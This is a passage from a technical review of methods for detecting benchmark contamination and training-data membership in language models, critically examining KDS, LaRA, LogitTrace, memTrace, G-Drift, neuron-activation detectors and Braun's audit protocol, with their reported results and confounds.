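Choi and colleagues tested the score on WikiMIA, BookMIA and ArxivTection, a similar collection of passages from scientific papers. From each one they built mixtures in which the share of seen texts rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. Every mixture had the same number of texts, 4,000 for BookMIA and 700 for the others, and they repeated the procedure with five random selections. The model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. These are the rank correlations between each score and the share of seen texts:

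| Score | WikiMIA | BookMIA | ArxivTection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDS | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Perplexity | 0.933 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| Min-K% | 0.893 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.016 | 0.996 | 0.693 | 0.568 |
| Change in perplexity after fine-tuning | 0.979 | −0.777 | 0.992 | 0.398 |
| Zlib | 0.968 | −1.000 | 0.997 | 0.322 |
| Item order | 0.080 | Not run | Not run | – |

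KDS had the highest average, but its lead over perplexity and Min-K% comes mostly from WikiMIA. On ArxivTection, perplexity and Min-K% ordered the mixtures perfectly, while KDS did not. The order test's low score is uninformative because these texts did not enter the training data as one file in a fixed order.

Zlib's correlation of −1.000 on BookMIA shows how little a near-perfect correlation proves. Zlib ordered the mixtures perfectly, but backwards. For any score that averages over items, the expected value for a mixture with a share $\lambda$ of seen texts is

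$$\lambda\, m_{\text{seen}} + (1-\lambda)\, m_{\text{unseen}}$$

where the two $m$'s are the average scores of seen and unseen texts. This is a straight line in $\lambda$. With enough texts per mixture, any consistent difference between the two groups, whatever its cause, produces a correlation near 1 or −1.

The difference can be small. The detector in the earlier example had an AUC of 0.60 on single items. If each mixture were an independent sample of 700 texts, the mixture's average score would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.94 with its share of seen texts. KDS benefits from the same kind of averaging, but this calculation applies to it only roughly because KDS sums over pairs instead of items.

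A single score can also be noisy even when the correlation is high. Scores for different random selections with the same share of seen texts differed from their mean by an average of 14% on WikiMIA and 25% on ArxivTection.

### Which parts of the method matter

KDS's performance depends mostly on fine-tuning. When Choi and colleagues replaced KDS on WikiMIA with the average similarity before fine-tuning, the rank correlation fell from 0.999 to 0.683. This result bears most directly on static measures of geometry, because average similarity measures spread.

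Some of that drop may come from mixing seen and unseen texts. If the texts in each group resemble one another more than they resemble those in the other group, a half-and-half mixture will have a lower average similarity than either pure set. Average similarity would then fall and rise again as the share of seen texts increased, even if the two groups had clearly different geometry.

The weighting of close pairs hardly affects the correlation unless $\gamma$ is large. Without the weighting, the correlation was 0.998. Replacing the similarity formula with Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or a dot product gave 0.998 or 0.999. The correlation was 0.999 for every value of $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 1, but fell to 0.801 at $\gamma = 10$. Choi and colleagues suggest that numerical errors caused the drop. Another possible reason is that the weights become too uneven, since a pair at a squared distance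 of 0.5 then has a weight of only 0.007.

Later layers gave the strongest correlations, which supports using the final one. The method was more sensitive to the fine-tuning procedure:

| Epochs | Model updated after | Rank correlation (standard deviation over five runs) | Pearson correlation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every 4 items | 0.999 (0.00) | 0.993 (0.00) |
| 1 | The whole dataset | 0.908 (0.18) | 0.916 (0.13) |
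| 4 | Every 4 items | 0.983 (0.02) | 0.643 (0.43) |
| 4 | The whole dataset | 0.846 (0.15) | 0.875 (0.08) |

More training may hurt because the model has already seen every item by the end of the first epoch. An auditor with a real benchmark has no known mixtures to tune these settings on, and the best settings could differ between models. With the standard settings, the rank correlation on WikiMIA was 0.982 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.892 for Phi-3-small.

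The method is at least cheap. Fine-tuning on 700 texts took 39 seconds on one GPU, and on 4,000 texts about nine minutes.

### Do dates explain the result?

In all three collections, the unseen texts are newer than the seen ones. A model may need to adapt more to newer texts because they cover unfamiliar events and use unfamiliar terms. KDS would then order the mixtures correctly even if the model had never trained on the older texts.

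Choi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ran a further test on six parts of the Pile, using samples of 500 texts. They treated texts from the training portion as seen and those from the validation portion as unseen. The rank correlation averaged 0.944 across the six parts. It was 1.000 for Enron emails and StackExchange, 0.982 for philosophy papers, and between 0.89 and 0.90 for Wikipedia, HackerNews and general web pages.

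This is the best evidence for KDS, since the two portions come from the same sources. The result is also strong compared with other detectors' results on such data. By the rough calculation above, it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62 on single texts, while the likelihood scores Kwak and Kim tested on the Pile averaged about 0.52 outside source code.

But Choi and colleagues do not say which model they used for this test. If it was the Mistral model from their main experiments, nobody outside the company knows whether it trained on the Pile, or on the validation portion too. If the model had seen both the training and validation portions, or neither, the correlation would have to come from other differences between them. Some parts of the Pile do have such differences because, as Braun notes, its documents are ordered in time and some of its sources change over time.

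Repeating the test on the Pythia models, which are known to have been trained on the Pile's training portion, would remove the doubt about membership. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* did this for another method, LLM Dataset Inference, which combines several likelihood scores over many texts. With 2,000 texts per set, the method correctly identified the training portion of HackerNews, StackExchange and Europarl (proceedings of the European Parliament) for all four sizes of Pythia, without flagging the test portions. It missed the training portion of the general web pages at every size. Some parts of the Pile therefore contain a detectable signal. Because this method failed on the web pages, KDS's correlation of 0.895 there would be a notable success if the labels were right.

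### Ranking real benchmarks

KDS is intended for finding which of several benchmarks a model has seen least. Choi and colleagues scored 11 test sets on each of 13 models. They rescaled each model's scores so that the highest was 1 and the lowest was 0, and warn against comparing scores between models. On average, MATH-500 looked most contaminated and HellaSwag least.

The ranking follows the number of items almost exactly. The rank correlation between a test set's size and its average position is 0.98, with small sets looking most contaminated. The formula itself can produce this pattern. If the average pair had the same similarity and changed by the same amount in every benchmark, the sum would grow with the square of the number of items, while $E$ would grow only in proportion to that number. The size of the score would then be proportional to the number of items. For instance, a benchmark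 of 10,000 items would score about 20 times as far below zero as one of 500, with no difference in contamination. The last column shows the rescaled scores that size alone would produce:

| Test set | Items | Average rank (1 = most contaminated) | Average rescaled score | Predicted from size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU, high-school psychology | 544 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
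| OpenBookQA | 500 | 3.5 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| MMLU, professional psychology | 798 | 4.3 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 4.8 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMLU, professional law | 1,101 | 5.1 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 6.5 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| PIQA | 3,084 | 8.4 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 8.9 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 9.6 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 10.0 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

For the eight smallest test sets, the prediction is within 0.04 of the actual average. A larger benchmark also requires more updates during the single epoch, which could increase the changes further. The controlled experiments avoided this problem because all mixtures from one collection were the same size.

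Choi and colleagues intended the normalizer $E$ to limit the influence of benchmark size. They took a square root because the sum of similarities seemed to grow linearly with the number of texts, with an $R^2$ of 0.977 for a straight-line fit. This is weak evidence of linear growth, because a straight line fits a pure quadratic just as well over a fourfold range of sizes. Even if the growth were linear, the square root would not fully cancel the effect of size.

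Real contamination could still account for part of the ranking. infini-gram-mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which searches large bodies of text for test items, lists overlap rates of about 11% to 30% for OpenBookQA and almost zero for HellaSwag. KDS puts these two in the same order, but so does ranking them by size. The size pattern also has exceptions in individual models. For Phi-3-medium, MNLI had a rescaled score of 1.00 despite its 9,815 items.

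Drawing 500 items from every benchmark would remove the effect of size, but other differences would remain. If fine-tuning shifts all the vectors in nearly the same direction, the distances between them hardly change. This is more likely when the items resemble one another, so a clean benchmark built from a single template could look contaminated. Text that the model predicts poorly leads to larger updates, so a leaked benchmark with difficult items might look cleaner than an unleaked one with easy items. Choi and colleagues did not test either possibility.

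KDS also doesn't give the share of items that leaked. Suppose a benchmark scores −70. If a fully clean version would score −100 and a fully leaked version −40, about half of the items have probably leaked. If those two scores were −75 and −25, the share would be about 10%. To find them, an auditor would need known seen and unseen items from the same benchmark, and anyone who had those would already know much about how many items leaked. The experiments don't show how the score relates to inflated accuracy, because they used ordinary texts instead of test questions with answers.

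### Later comparisons

KDS appears to have no published replication, and the main later comparisons of detectors for whole datasets leave it out. They include Min-K%, which performed almost as well as KDS on the mixtures. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tested how well several scores separate datasets that 11 models had trained on from newer datasets they had not. The AUC was 0.599 for Min-K% and 0.585 for average prediction error, the quantity behind perplexity. Differences in how predictable the texts are affect comparisons between datasets far more than comparisons within a mixture from one source, and KDS could lose accuracy in the same way.

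CoDeC did best among the scores in that comparison that use token probabilities, with an AUC of 0.961. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as an alternative that needs no fine-tuning. An auditor puts another item from the same dataset in front of each item, and the score is the percentage of items whose text the model then predicts less confidently. The extra example usually helps with an unfamiliar dataset, but adds little to a familiar one and may interfere with recall.

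CoDeC does badly in the setting where the reported evidence for KDS is strongest. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, CoDeC flagged both the training and test portions of all four parts of the Pile as contaminated, for every size of Pythia. Lau and colleagues argue that such splits are a poor test of corpus-level contamination, because the two portions share so many phrases that memorization and generalization are hard to tell apart. Their objection is fair when the question is whether a model knows a type of text, but closely matched sets are the right test for an auditor who wants to know whether the test items themselves leaked.

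Zawalski and colleagues also report a result that fits poorly with the idea behind KDS. When they fine-tuned models on datasets that were already in the training data, even small updates lowered the models' confidence early on. Confidence on unseen datasets improved, even at very high learning rates. They suggest that memorization depends on precise weight values, which small updates can disrupt.

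The two findings are compatible if a model's confidence can change while the distances between final-layer vectors stay nearly the same. But KDS treats any change in distance as a sign of unseen data. If fine-tuning also changed the distances between memorized items, a leaked benchmark would get a low score and appear uncontaminated.

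## Flagging single test items from their hidden states

KDS gives a whole benchmark one score, so an evaluator cannot use it to decide which questions to remove. With a detector that scores each question, the evaluator could remove the flagged ones and check whether the model does worse on the rest. Researchers have built several such detectors from hidden states. Of those described here, only LaRA uses geometric measures alone (distances and angles between vectors). The others are classifiers trained on items known or assumed to be in or out of the model's training data, and many of their features are not geometric. None of these detectors measures the dimension of a point cloud.

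### How LaRA scores a question

Gwak and colleagues built LaRA for models trained by reinforcement learning. They hypothesize that a model that has memorized a question depends on the question's exact details. Removing a detail should then change the hidden states more than it would for an unseen question, while harmless rewording should change them less.

To test a question, LaRA first has GPT-4o mini write several similar questions with the same structure but different numbers. For example, one geometry problem starts with two points at a distance of 1, and in a similar question the distance is 2. GPT-4o mini then blanks out the same key fact in every question, here the distance, and writes several paraphrases of each blanked question. At every layer, LaRA averages the vectors of all the tokens in each text to get one vector per text.

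Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the vectors of question $i$ with and without the key fact, where question 0 is the one being tested and the rest are the similar ones. LaRA computes three measures at each layer:

$$\text{RSM} = \frac{\|\Delta_0\| - \mu_S}{\sigma_S}, \qquad \text{DC} = \cos(\Delta_0, \bar\Delta), \qquad \text{RSI} = \frac{R_0 - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

- Representation shift magnitude (RSM) compares how far the tested question moves with how far the similar ones move, where $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the similar questions' shifts. If they move by 2, 3 and 4 and the tested question moves by 5, RSM is 2.
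- Directional collapse (DC) is the cosine similarity between the tested question's shift and the average shift $\bar\Delta$ of the similar questions. It is 1 if both point in the same direction.
- The representation stability index (RSI) makes the same comparison as RSM for $R$, the average distance of a blanked question's paraphrases from their centre. Despite the name, a low RSI means that the vectors are more stable.

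Gwak and colleagues' score assumes that a leaked question has a high RSM, a high DC and a low RSI. The DC assumption is the least obvious, because a memorized question might just as easily react differently from its unseen relatives, which would lower its alignment with them.

RSM and RSI can become very large when the similar questions happen to react almost identically. If they move by 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, the same shift of 5 gives an RSM of 20. LaRA therefore replaces each value $m$ with

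$$\tilde m = \text{sign}(m)\,\log(1+|m|)$$

which turns 2 and 20 into 1.1 and 3.0. It then compares the result with values from questions known to be clean:

$$z = \frac{\tilde m - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the clean values from their median. For normally distributed values, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, but a few extreme questions affect the MAD much less than the standard deviation. Finally, LaRA reverses the sign of RSI and averages $z$ over the three measures and all layers. The method requires no labelled members, but it does require clean questions of a similar kind.

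Because LaRA averages its measures, one of them can dominate the score. It wrongly flagged a clean geometry problem mainly because of DC, which had a standardized value of 9.8, compared with 1.2 for RSM and 0.4 for RSI.

### LaRA's results on three models

Gwak and colleagues tested three models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning: Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, LIMR and Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math. For each model, the members were 30 problems from its own reinforcement-learning data, and the non-members were 30 problems from AIME 2026. The table shows each method's AUC and the share of members it detected at a false positive rate of 5%. Self-Critique, an output-based check, has a model review its own reasoning and scores how confident and consistent the review is.

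| Method | Eurus | LIMR | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRA | 0.63, 19% | 0.80, 46% | 0.54, 4% |
| Perplexity | 0.68, 23% | 0.73, 13% | 0.49, 7% |
| Self-Critique | 0.70, 27% | 0.44, 0% | 0.42, 3% |
| LaRA and Self-Critique combined | 0.73, 31% | 0.47, 4% | 0.50, 8% |
| Min-K% | 0.32, 7% | 0.26, 3% | 0.50, 3% |

LaRA was clearly useful only on LIMR. On Eurus it did worse than perplexity and Self-Critique, and on Olmo it was close to guessing, as were all the other methods. Adding Self-Critique to LaRA helped on Eurus but sharply lowered the score on LIMR, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which to expect. Min-K% separated the two groups on Eurus and LIMR about as well as perplexity did, but ranked them in the wrong order.

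With so few problems, most of these differences could be luck. An AUC near 0.5 could be off by about 0.15 in either direction by chance. The detection rates are even less certain because the cut-off for a 5% false positive rate depends on one or two unusual AIME problems. One wrong flag among 30 clean problems is a rate of 3.3%, and two are 6.7%. When Gwak and colleagues resampled the Eurus problems, the interval for the combined score's detection rate after two further epochs of training was 0% to 92%. LaRA's detection rates also fit 26 members rather than 30 (46% is 12 of 26), so LaRA may not have scored every problem that the other methods did.

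Because the members and non-members come from different sources, they can differ in difficulty as well as date. Gwak and colleagues tried to match them by choosing Olympiad-level members, but one listed member only requires calculating the percentage by which a price of $8.50 exceeds one of $5.50. Given five attempts at each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Eurus was trained from, solved 8 of the 30 members and only one of the AIME problems. So the members were easier, or the model had already seen some of them in pretraining. Running LaRA on that original model would show how much of the signal existed before reinforcement learning.

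A second experiment deals with the difference in source. Gwak and colleagues used two sets of logic puzzles, KK and SAT, and took both members and non-members from the same set. They tested Eurus and LIMR after one and two epochs of training:

| Model | LaRA (AUC) | Self-Critique (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| LIMR | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.46 to 0.53 |

This is the best evidence for LaRA, because its AUC on LIMR is as high as in the first experiment. A difference in source is thus a less likely explanation there, although these tests are also small.

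### The direction of LaRA's signal

The measures did not always move in the direction that the score assumes. Gwak and colleagues compared members with non-members in early, middle and late layers:

| Measure | Assumed value for members | Eurus | LIMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | Higher | Higher at all depths | Higher, but hardly in late layers after more training |
| DC | Higher | Similar at first, lower after more training | Much lower at all depths |
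| RSI | Lower | Lower, mainly in early and middle layers | Higher, especially after more training |

The DC result for LIMR is hard to reconcile with the detector's performance. Members' DC was 0.85 to 1.25 standard deviations lower, so a score that treats high DC as evidence of contamination should have an AUC of about 0.2 to 0.3. Yet Gwak and colleagues report an AUC of 0.71 for DC alone on the same model. They also describe the lower values as stronger collapse, although collapse, as they define it, means high DC. One of the two results may have the wrong sign. Until someone resolves this, LaRA does not show whether memorization makes a question's response more or less like that of its neighbours.

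It is also unclear whether the signal grows with training. In the main results for Eurus, LaRA's AUC rises from 0.63 to 0.68 and then 0.70 as training continues. A second table, which tests the measures separately, lists the same three values for the full score, but in the order 0.68, 0.70, 0.63.

In a comparison of ways to alter a question, adding an irrelevant sentence gave the highest AUC, 0.69, so removing key information may not be the important part of the method. The number of blanks mattered about as much as the choice of alteration. On Eurus, the AUC was 0.62 with one blank, 0.77 with three and 0.69 with four. An auditor who tried several settings on 60 problems and kept the best would probably overestimate the detector's performance.

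### How many flags would be wrong

Even LaRA's best result would produce an unreliable list of leaked questions. Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items leaked, and that the detector finds 46% of them with a false positive rate of 5%, as on LIMR:

| | Leaked | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 46 | 45 | 91 |
| Not flagged | 54 | 855 | 909 |

About half of the flags (45 of 91) are wrong, and the detector misses more than half of the leaked items. If the false positive rate on LIMR were really 3.3% or 6.7%, the share of wrong flags would be 39% or 57%. At the 19% detection rate from Eurus, the detector would flag 19 leaked items and 45 clean ones, so 70% of the flags would be wrong.

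The flags would still help someone who can check items by hand, because about half of the flagged items leaked, compared with a tenth of the whole benchmark. But removing the flagged items would not produce a clean test, because about 6% of the remaining items would still be leaked.

For nine out of ten flags to be right at the same detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about 5 of the 900 clean items, a false positive rate of about 0.6%. A test with 30 clean problems is too small to establish a rate that low, because even if the detector flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 10%. Ruling out a rate above 0.6% would take about 500 clean problems with no wrong flags.

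### LogitTrace: how early an answer forms

In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems with numerical answers to test whether a model settles on a remembered answer in an earlier layer than on one it has to work out. Joshi and colleagues did not make this comparison.

LogitTrace takes the hidden state at the position where the answer begins and, as Joshi and colleagues did, converts each layer's vector directly into token probabilities. It keeps only the ten digits and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If $P_l(d)$ is the probability of digit $d$ at layer $l$, its share and the entropy of all ten shares are

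$$p_l(d) = \frac{P_l(d)}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} P_l(j)}, \qquad H_l = -\sum_{d=0}^{9} p_l(d)\log p_l(d)$$

The entropy is 2.30 if all ten digits are equally likely, and 0.50 if one digit has a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. An early fall in entropy therefore means one digit dominates early.

The ten shares, the entropy and the largest share make 12 numbers per layer, and their changes from the previous layer make another 12. A small neural network then learns to tell contaminated items from clean ones using these 24 curves. LogitTrace is therefore a trained classifier that uses ten particular quantities from each hidden state and does not measure the shape of a point cloud.

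The rescaling can exaggerate how far a decision has formed. If the digits together have a probability of 0.1% at an early layer and 7 alone has 0.09%, the rescaled probability of 7 is 90%, even though the model is barely predicting a digit.

### How LogitTrace's labels were made

He and colleagues did not know which problems were in the training data, so they labelled a problem from AIME 1983–2024 or MATH-500 as contaminated if the model could complete its text exactly when given part of it. The clean problems came from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench. They describe these as newer than the models, but Minerva Math dates from 2022, and Qwen-3-8B came out in April 2025, after that year's AIME. The completion check also flagged 9% to 14% of the supposedly clean problems, depending on the model.

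These labels leave out items that a model has memorized but does not recite, which are the ones for which an internal detector would be most useful. By definition, a completion check finds every item labeled contaminated in this test.

The table gives the percentage of contaminated items that LogitTrace flagged, followed by the percentage of clean items it wrongly flagged. The translations are into French.

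| Model | Original | Rephrased | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 95.6, 5.6 | 63.1, 2.2 | 20.0, 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 89.4, 5.6 | 56.2, 2.6 | 64.2, 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7, 12.8 | 63.0, 4.1 | 46.4, 4.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.5, 14.8 | 93.1, 13.1 | 78.1, 10.1 |

On the original wording, LogitTrace did not consistently outperform perplexity, which flagged 96.1% of the contaminated items and 3.8% of the clean ones for Qwen-2.5-Math-7B. LogitTrace had an advantage when the items were rephrased. For Qwen-2.5-7B, perplexity found only 29.2% of the rephrased items, and the completion check found 16.7%.

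Part of the drop in LogitTrace's detection rate comes from the cut-off. For Qwen-2.5-7B, rephrasing lowered detection from 95.6% to 63.1% but the AUC only from 0.98 to 0.94. The scores still separated contaminated from uncontaminated items well, but fewer contaminated items exceeded the old cut-off. An auditor could set a new cut-off but would need more labelled items.

The rephrasing test may have a flaw. He and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the problems and held out 20%. The percentages for clean items fit a sample of 54 in the original wording, but 267 in the rephrased and translated versions. This suggests that the reworded sets include problems whose originals the classifier had trained on. If so, the classifier may have learned features of those problems, and part of its robustness to rewording would be an artefact.

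The contaminated problems may also be easier than the clean ones, in which case an early answer could indicate an easy question. When He and colleagues ran LogitTrace on the mathematics questions in MMLU, it classified 94.9% of them as seen, and the model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on these than on the rest. They take this as support for the detector, since earlier work had reported contamination in MMLU. But the questions have no contamination labels, so the result could equally mean that the detector picks out questions that are easy for the model.

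The evidence that the signal appears in early layers is weaker than it looks. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a classifier using only the first third of the layers had an F1 score (which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of contaminated items found) of 68.7%, compared with 95.2% for all layers. But contaminated items outnumbered clean ones by about two to one, so flagging every item would have scored about 81%.

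He and colleagues also averaged each curve over the layers before classifying it, and the AUC dropped to 0.50. Their data preparation had already shifted every curve to an average of zero, so the averages could not differ between items. The comparison therefore cannot support their conclusion that the order of the layers contains critical information, or show how important individual layers are.

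### Fine-tuning Llama on the target problems

He and colleagues also changed the model's exposure directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a set of problems for 32 epochs using LoRA. They tested the same problems with a detector they had trained beforehand and kept fixed. A higher rank for LoRA's added matrices gives fine-tuning more parameters to adjust, which allows more memorization.

| LoRA rank | Problems completed exactly | Problems flagged |
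|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| 32 | 52.2% | 29.7% |
| 128 | 69.8% | 39.9% |
| 512 | 78.5% | 45.1% |

This is LogitTrace's most convincing result, because only the model changes. The problems stay the same, so differences in their source or date cannot explain the increase. Fine-tuning moves the hidden states in the direction that the detector associates with contamination.

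After 32 passes over the problems, the detector flagged fewer than half of them. At the highest rank, the model completed at least a third of all the problems word for word without the detector flagging them. This may be because He and colleagues appear to have trained on the text of the problems without the answers. LogitTrace is meant to detect stored answers, and a model trained this way could recite a problem without having stored its answer.

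Training on any similar mathematics might also make answers form earlier. Ruling this out would require a second model, fine-tuned for just as long on other problems of the same kind. If that model's scores on the target problems rose as much, LogitTrace would be detecting training on similar problems rather than exposure to the target problems themselves.

### Other classifiers trained on internal features

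Four other detectors also learn from labelled items. Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, introduced memTrace, which combines about 2,000 features of a model's hidden states, attention and predictions. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, measured how an item's hidden state reacts to one small change in the weights. Two detectors use the activations of individual neurons: NA-PDD, from Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, and NART, from Tan, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Was My Data Used for Training?*

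| Detector | What it measures | Geometric? | Labelled items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRA | Distances and angles between a question's variants | Yes | Clean ones only |
| LogitTrace | Digit probabilities at each layer | No | Both kinds |
| memTrace | Confidence, attention and movement between layers | Partly | Both kinds |
| G-Drift | Prediction error and movement after a weight change | Partly | Both kinds |
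| NA-PDD | Which neurons are active | No | Both kinds |
| NART | Activations of the last token at all layers | No | Both kinds |

### memTrace

The geometric part of memTrace measures how far each token's vector moves from one layer to the next and how much its direction changes. Makhija and colleagues expected the network to process memorized text through a shortcut, with smaller movements between layers. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, combines these features with memTrace's other features. For Pythia-1B, 431 of the 2,085 features describe movement between layers.

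On MIMIR's Wikipedia text, taken from the Pile, memTrace had an AUC of 0.89 for Pythia-1B, compared with 0.50 for perplexity. memTrace's average AUC over several datasets and models was 0.85. Prediction confidence, rather than geometry, was the most important group of features on every dataset except source code, where attention came first. Movement between layers ranked second or third.

The model's confidence varied more from token to token on text it had seen (members) than on text it had not (non-members). Makhija and colleagues had expected the opposite, but this variation was still one of the strongest features. The random forest can use a difference in either direction, so a high AUC does not confirm the explanation that led researchers to include a feature.

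When BERT replaced about 15% of the words in the training texts, memTrace recognized only 13% to 27% of the altered versions. A detector that relied only on topic should have recognized more, so this is some evidence that memTrace responds to exact wording. However, memTrace also classified nearly all the altered texts from outside the training set as unseen, so replacing words may have made any text look unseen, whatever its source. Either way, memTrace would miss most reworded leaked items.

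### G-Drift

G-Drift is close to a single-item version of KDS, but it changes the weights in the opposite direction, with one step that makes an item's correct answer less likely. It records the last layer's hidden state before and after the step, the distance between the two states, and the position of each along one random direction. A logistic regression combines these with the model's prediction error and its raw score for the answer, both before and after the step.

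The AUC was between 0.90 and nearly 1.00 on three question-and-answer datasets, but the test was much too easy. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the members, while the non-members were either facts from after the models' training or questions paired with wrong answers. If the member is "What is the capital of France? Paris", a non-member could be a similar question with a wrong answer. A detector can therefore succeed by recognizing which answers the model represents as true, without detecting whether the model was exposed to the item.

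The measurements taken after the weight change added little to the information in the original prediction and hidden state. Removing them lowered the AUC on WikiMIA questions from 0.960 to 0.950 for a Llama model and from 0.999 to 0.991 for a Gemma model.

Whether members move more or less than non-members depends on how the movement is measured. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance that hidden states moved was slightly larger for members (0.722 against 0.703), but the change along the random direction was smaller (0.332 against 0.505). The abstract reports smaller drift for memorized items, while the introduction reports stronger drift. The distance result does not support the assumption behind KDS that seen items move less, although G-Drift's step pushes the model away from an answer rather than towards a text, as KDS does.

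### Neuron-activation detectors

NA-PDD uses 100 texts that the model was trained on (members) and 100 that it was not (non-members). For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, it counts how many texts in each group activate the neuron. A neuron that is active for 60 members and 30 non-members is labeled a "member neuron" because its ratio of 2 exceeds the threshold of 1.5. The score for a new text is the share of member neurons it activates divided by the share of non-member neurons it activates, using the ten layers where the numbers of the two kinds differ most.

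NA-PDD's AUC depended heavily on where the non-members came from:

| Test set | Non-members | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CCNewsPDD | News articles rewritten by a machine | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| WikiMIA | Newer Wikipedia text | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| ArxivMIA | Abstracts of scientific papers | 0.57 to 0.59 |

Tang and colleagues created CCNewsPDD to remove the difference in dates between members and non-members. All its articles date from August 2017, but to obtain non-members they translated half of them into French and back, replaced words using BERT, or had another model rewrite them. Only the non-members are therefore machine-edited, and neurons that respond to awkward phrasing would be enough to separate the two groups. The much lower results on the other two sets suggest that this happened.

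NART has a better design, because its members and non-members come from the same sources and period. Tan and colleagues collected Wikipedia pages, news articles and scientific papers from after the models' training, fine-tuned each model on some of them (the members), and used the rest as non-members. NART takes the last token's activations at all layers from each passage. It then trains a network to place members near other members and far from non-members, and gives a new passage the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Because NART learns this closeness from labels, its results do not show whether memorization compresses the model's own hidden states.

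Across seven models and three collections, NART's AUC ranged from 0.965 to 0.999. On the Wikipedia pages with GPT2-xl, NART reached 0.992 and Min-K% only 0.694. If the fine-tuning texts were chosen at random, these results are strong evidence that recent fine-tuning leaves a trace in a model's activations that is mostly not detectable from output probabilities. They are weaker evidence about a test question that appeared a few times among trillions of tokens of pretraining data, where the trace is likely to be much fainter. To train the detector, an auditor would also need texts of the same kind labelled as members of the training data, which few people outside the developer have.

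## Tests that rule out other differences between seen and unseen items

An auditor who has no labelled training texts can create some by contaminating a copy of the model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, started with texts that the model could not have seen, because they were newer than the model or had just been written by ChatGPT. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on a random half of these texts. They took the hidden state at the last token of each prompt from one layer of the copy, and trained a linear classifier on these states to tell the two halves apart. They applied the classifier to the original model to find texts from its pretraining data.

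On WikiMIA, whose members are older than its non-members, the classifier had an AUC of 0.698 for Pythia-2.8B, compared with 0.655 for the best output-based method. Liu and colleagues then tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Oren and colleagues had deliberately trained on benchmark items, using seen and unseen items from the same benchmark. The AUC was 0.540 for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions that appeared once in the training data, and 0.519 for CommonsenseQA, which appeared twice. With about 1,600 test items per benchmark, these values are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors above chance. A single copy may leave a faint signal, but it is far too weak for judging individual items.

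The drop does not prove that dates explain the WikiMIA result. Old Wikipedia passages probably appear many times in the training data, which would make them easier to detect than items that appear once or twice. The classifier also could not have learned about dates directly, because its training labels were random.

Dates could still have an indirect effect through the prompt, which ends with a question about whether the text is correct. Pythia's training data contain information about older events from many sources and none about events after 2023. The classifier may therefore detect whether the model learned about the event, even if it never trained on that passage. On a set of scientific abstracts, removing this prompt lowered the AUC from 0.592 to 0.543. This drop fits the explanation but could have other causes.

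*FiMMIA* (2025) tested recent text and image datasets for membership inference with simple classifiers that never query the model, and found severe differences between members and non-members of the training set in most of the datasets. In simulations, *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) found that a statistical correction can remove the advantage such differences give a detector.

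### Braun's protocol

Braun designed a stricter test in August 2026. It gives one verdict for a whole set of suspect items:

1. Collect reference items that the model has not seen and that nobody could tell from the suspect items by their text. There should be twice as many reference items as suspect items.
2. Run each item through the model, stop before the answer, and keep the last token's vector at every layer.
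3. At each layer, train a linear classifier to separate suspect items from reference items, and measure its accuracy on items held out from its training.
4. Check how well a "blind" classifier separates the two sets without using the audited model's processing of the text. Its features include item length, short character sequences and another model's token probabilities. If it does much better than chance, give no verdict.
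5. Split the reference items into two halves and repeat step 3 on them. Both halves are clean, so any accuracy above chance comes from differences in the text.
6. Subtract this baseline from the accuracy at each layer, and combine the layers into one number.
7. Shuffle the labels "suspect" and "reference" many times to see how often chance gives a number as large.

The split in step 5 is only partly random. Braun sorts the reference items by some feature of the text and puts items from opposite ends into different halves. Braun chooses the sorting strength at which, in the input embeddings, the two halves are about as easy to separate as the suspect and reference items. No layer has processed the text at that point, so the embeddings can reflect only differences between the words.

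The number in step 6 measures whether accuracy rises with depth. If $A_\ell$ is the classifier's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $B_\ell$ is the baseline, it is

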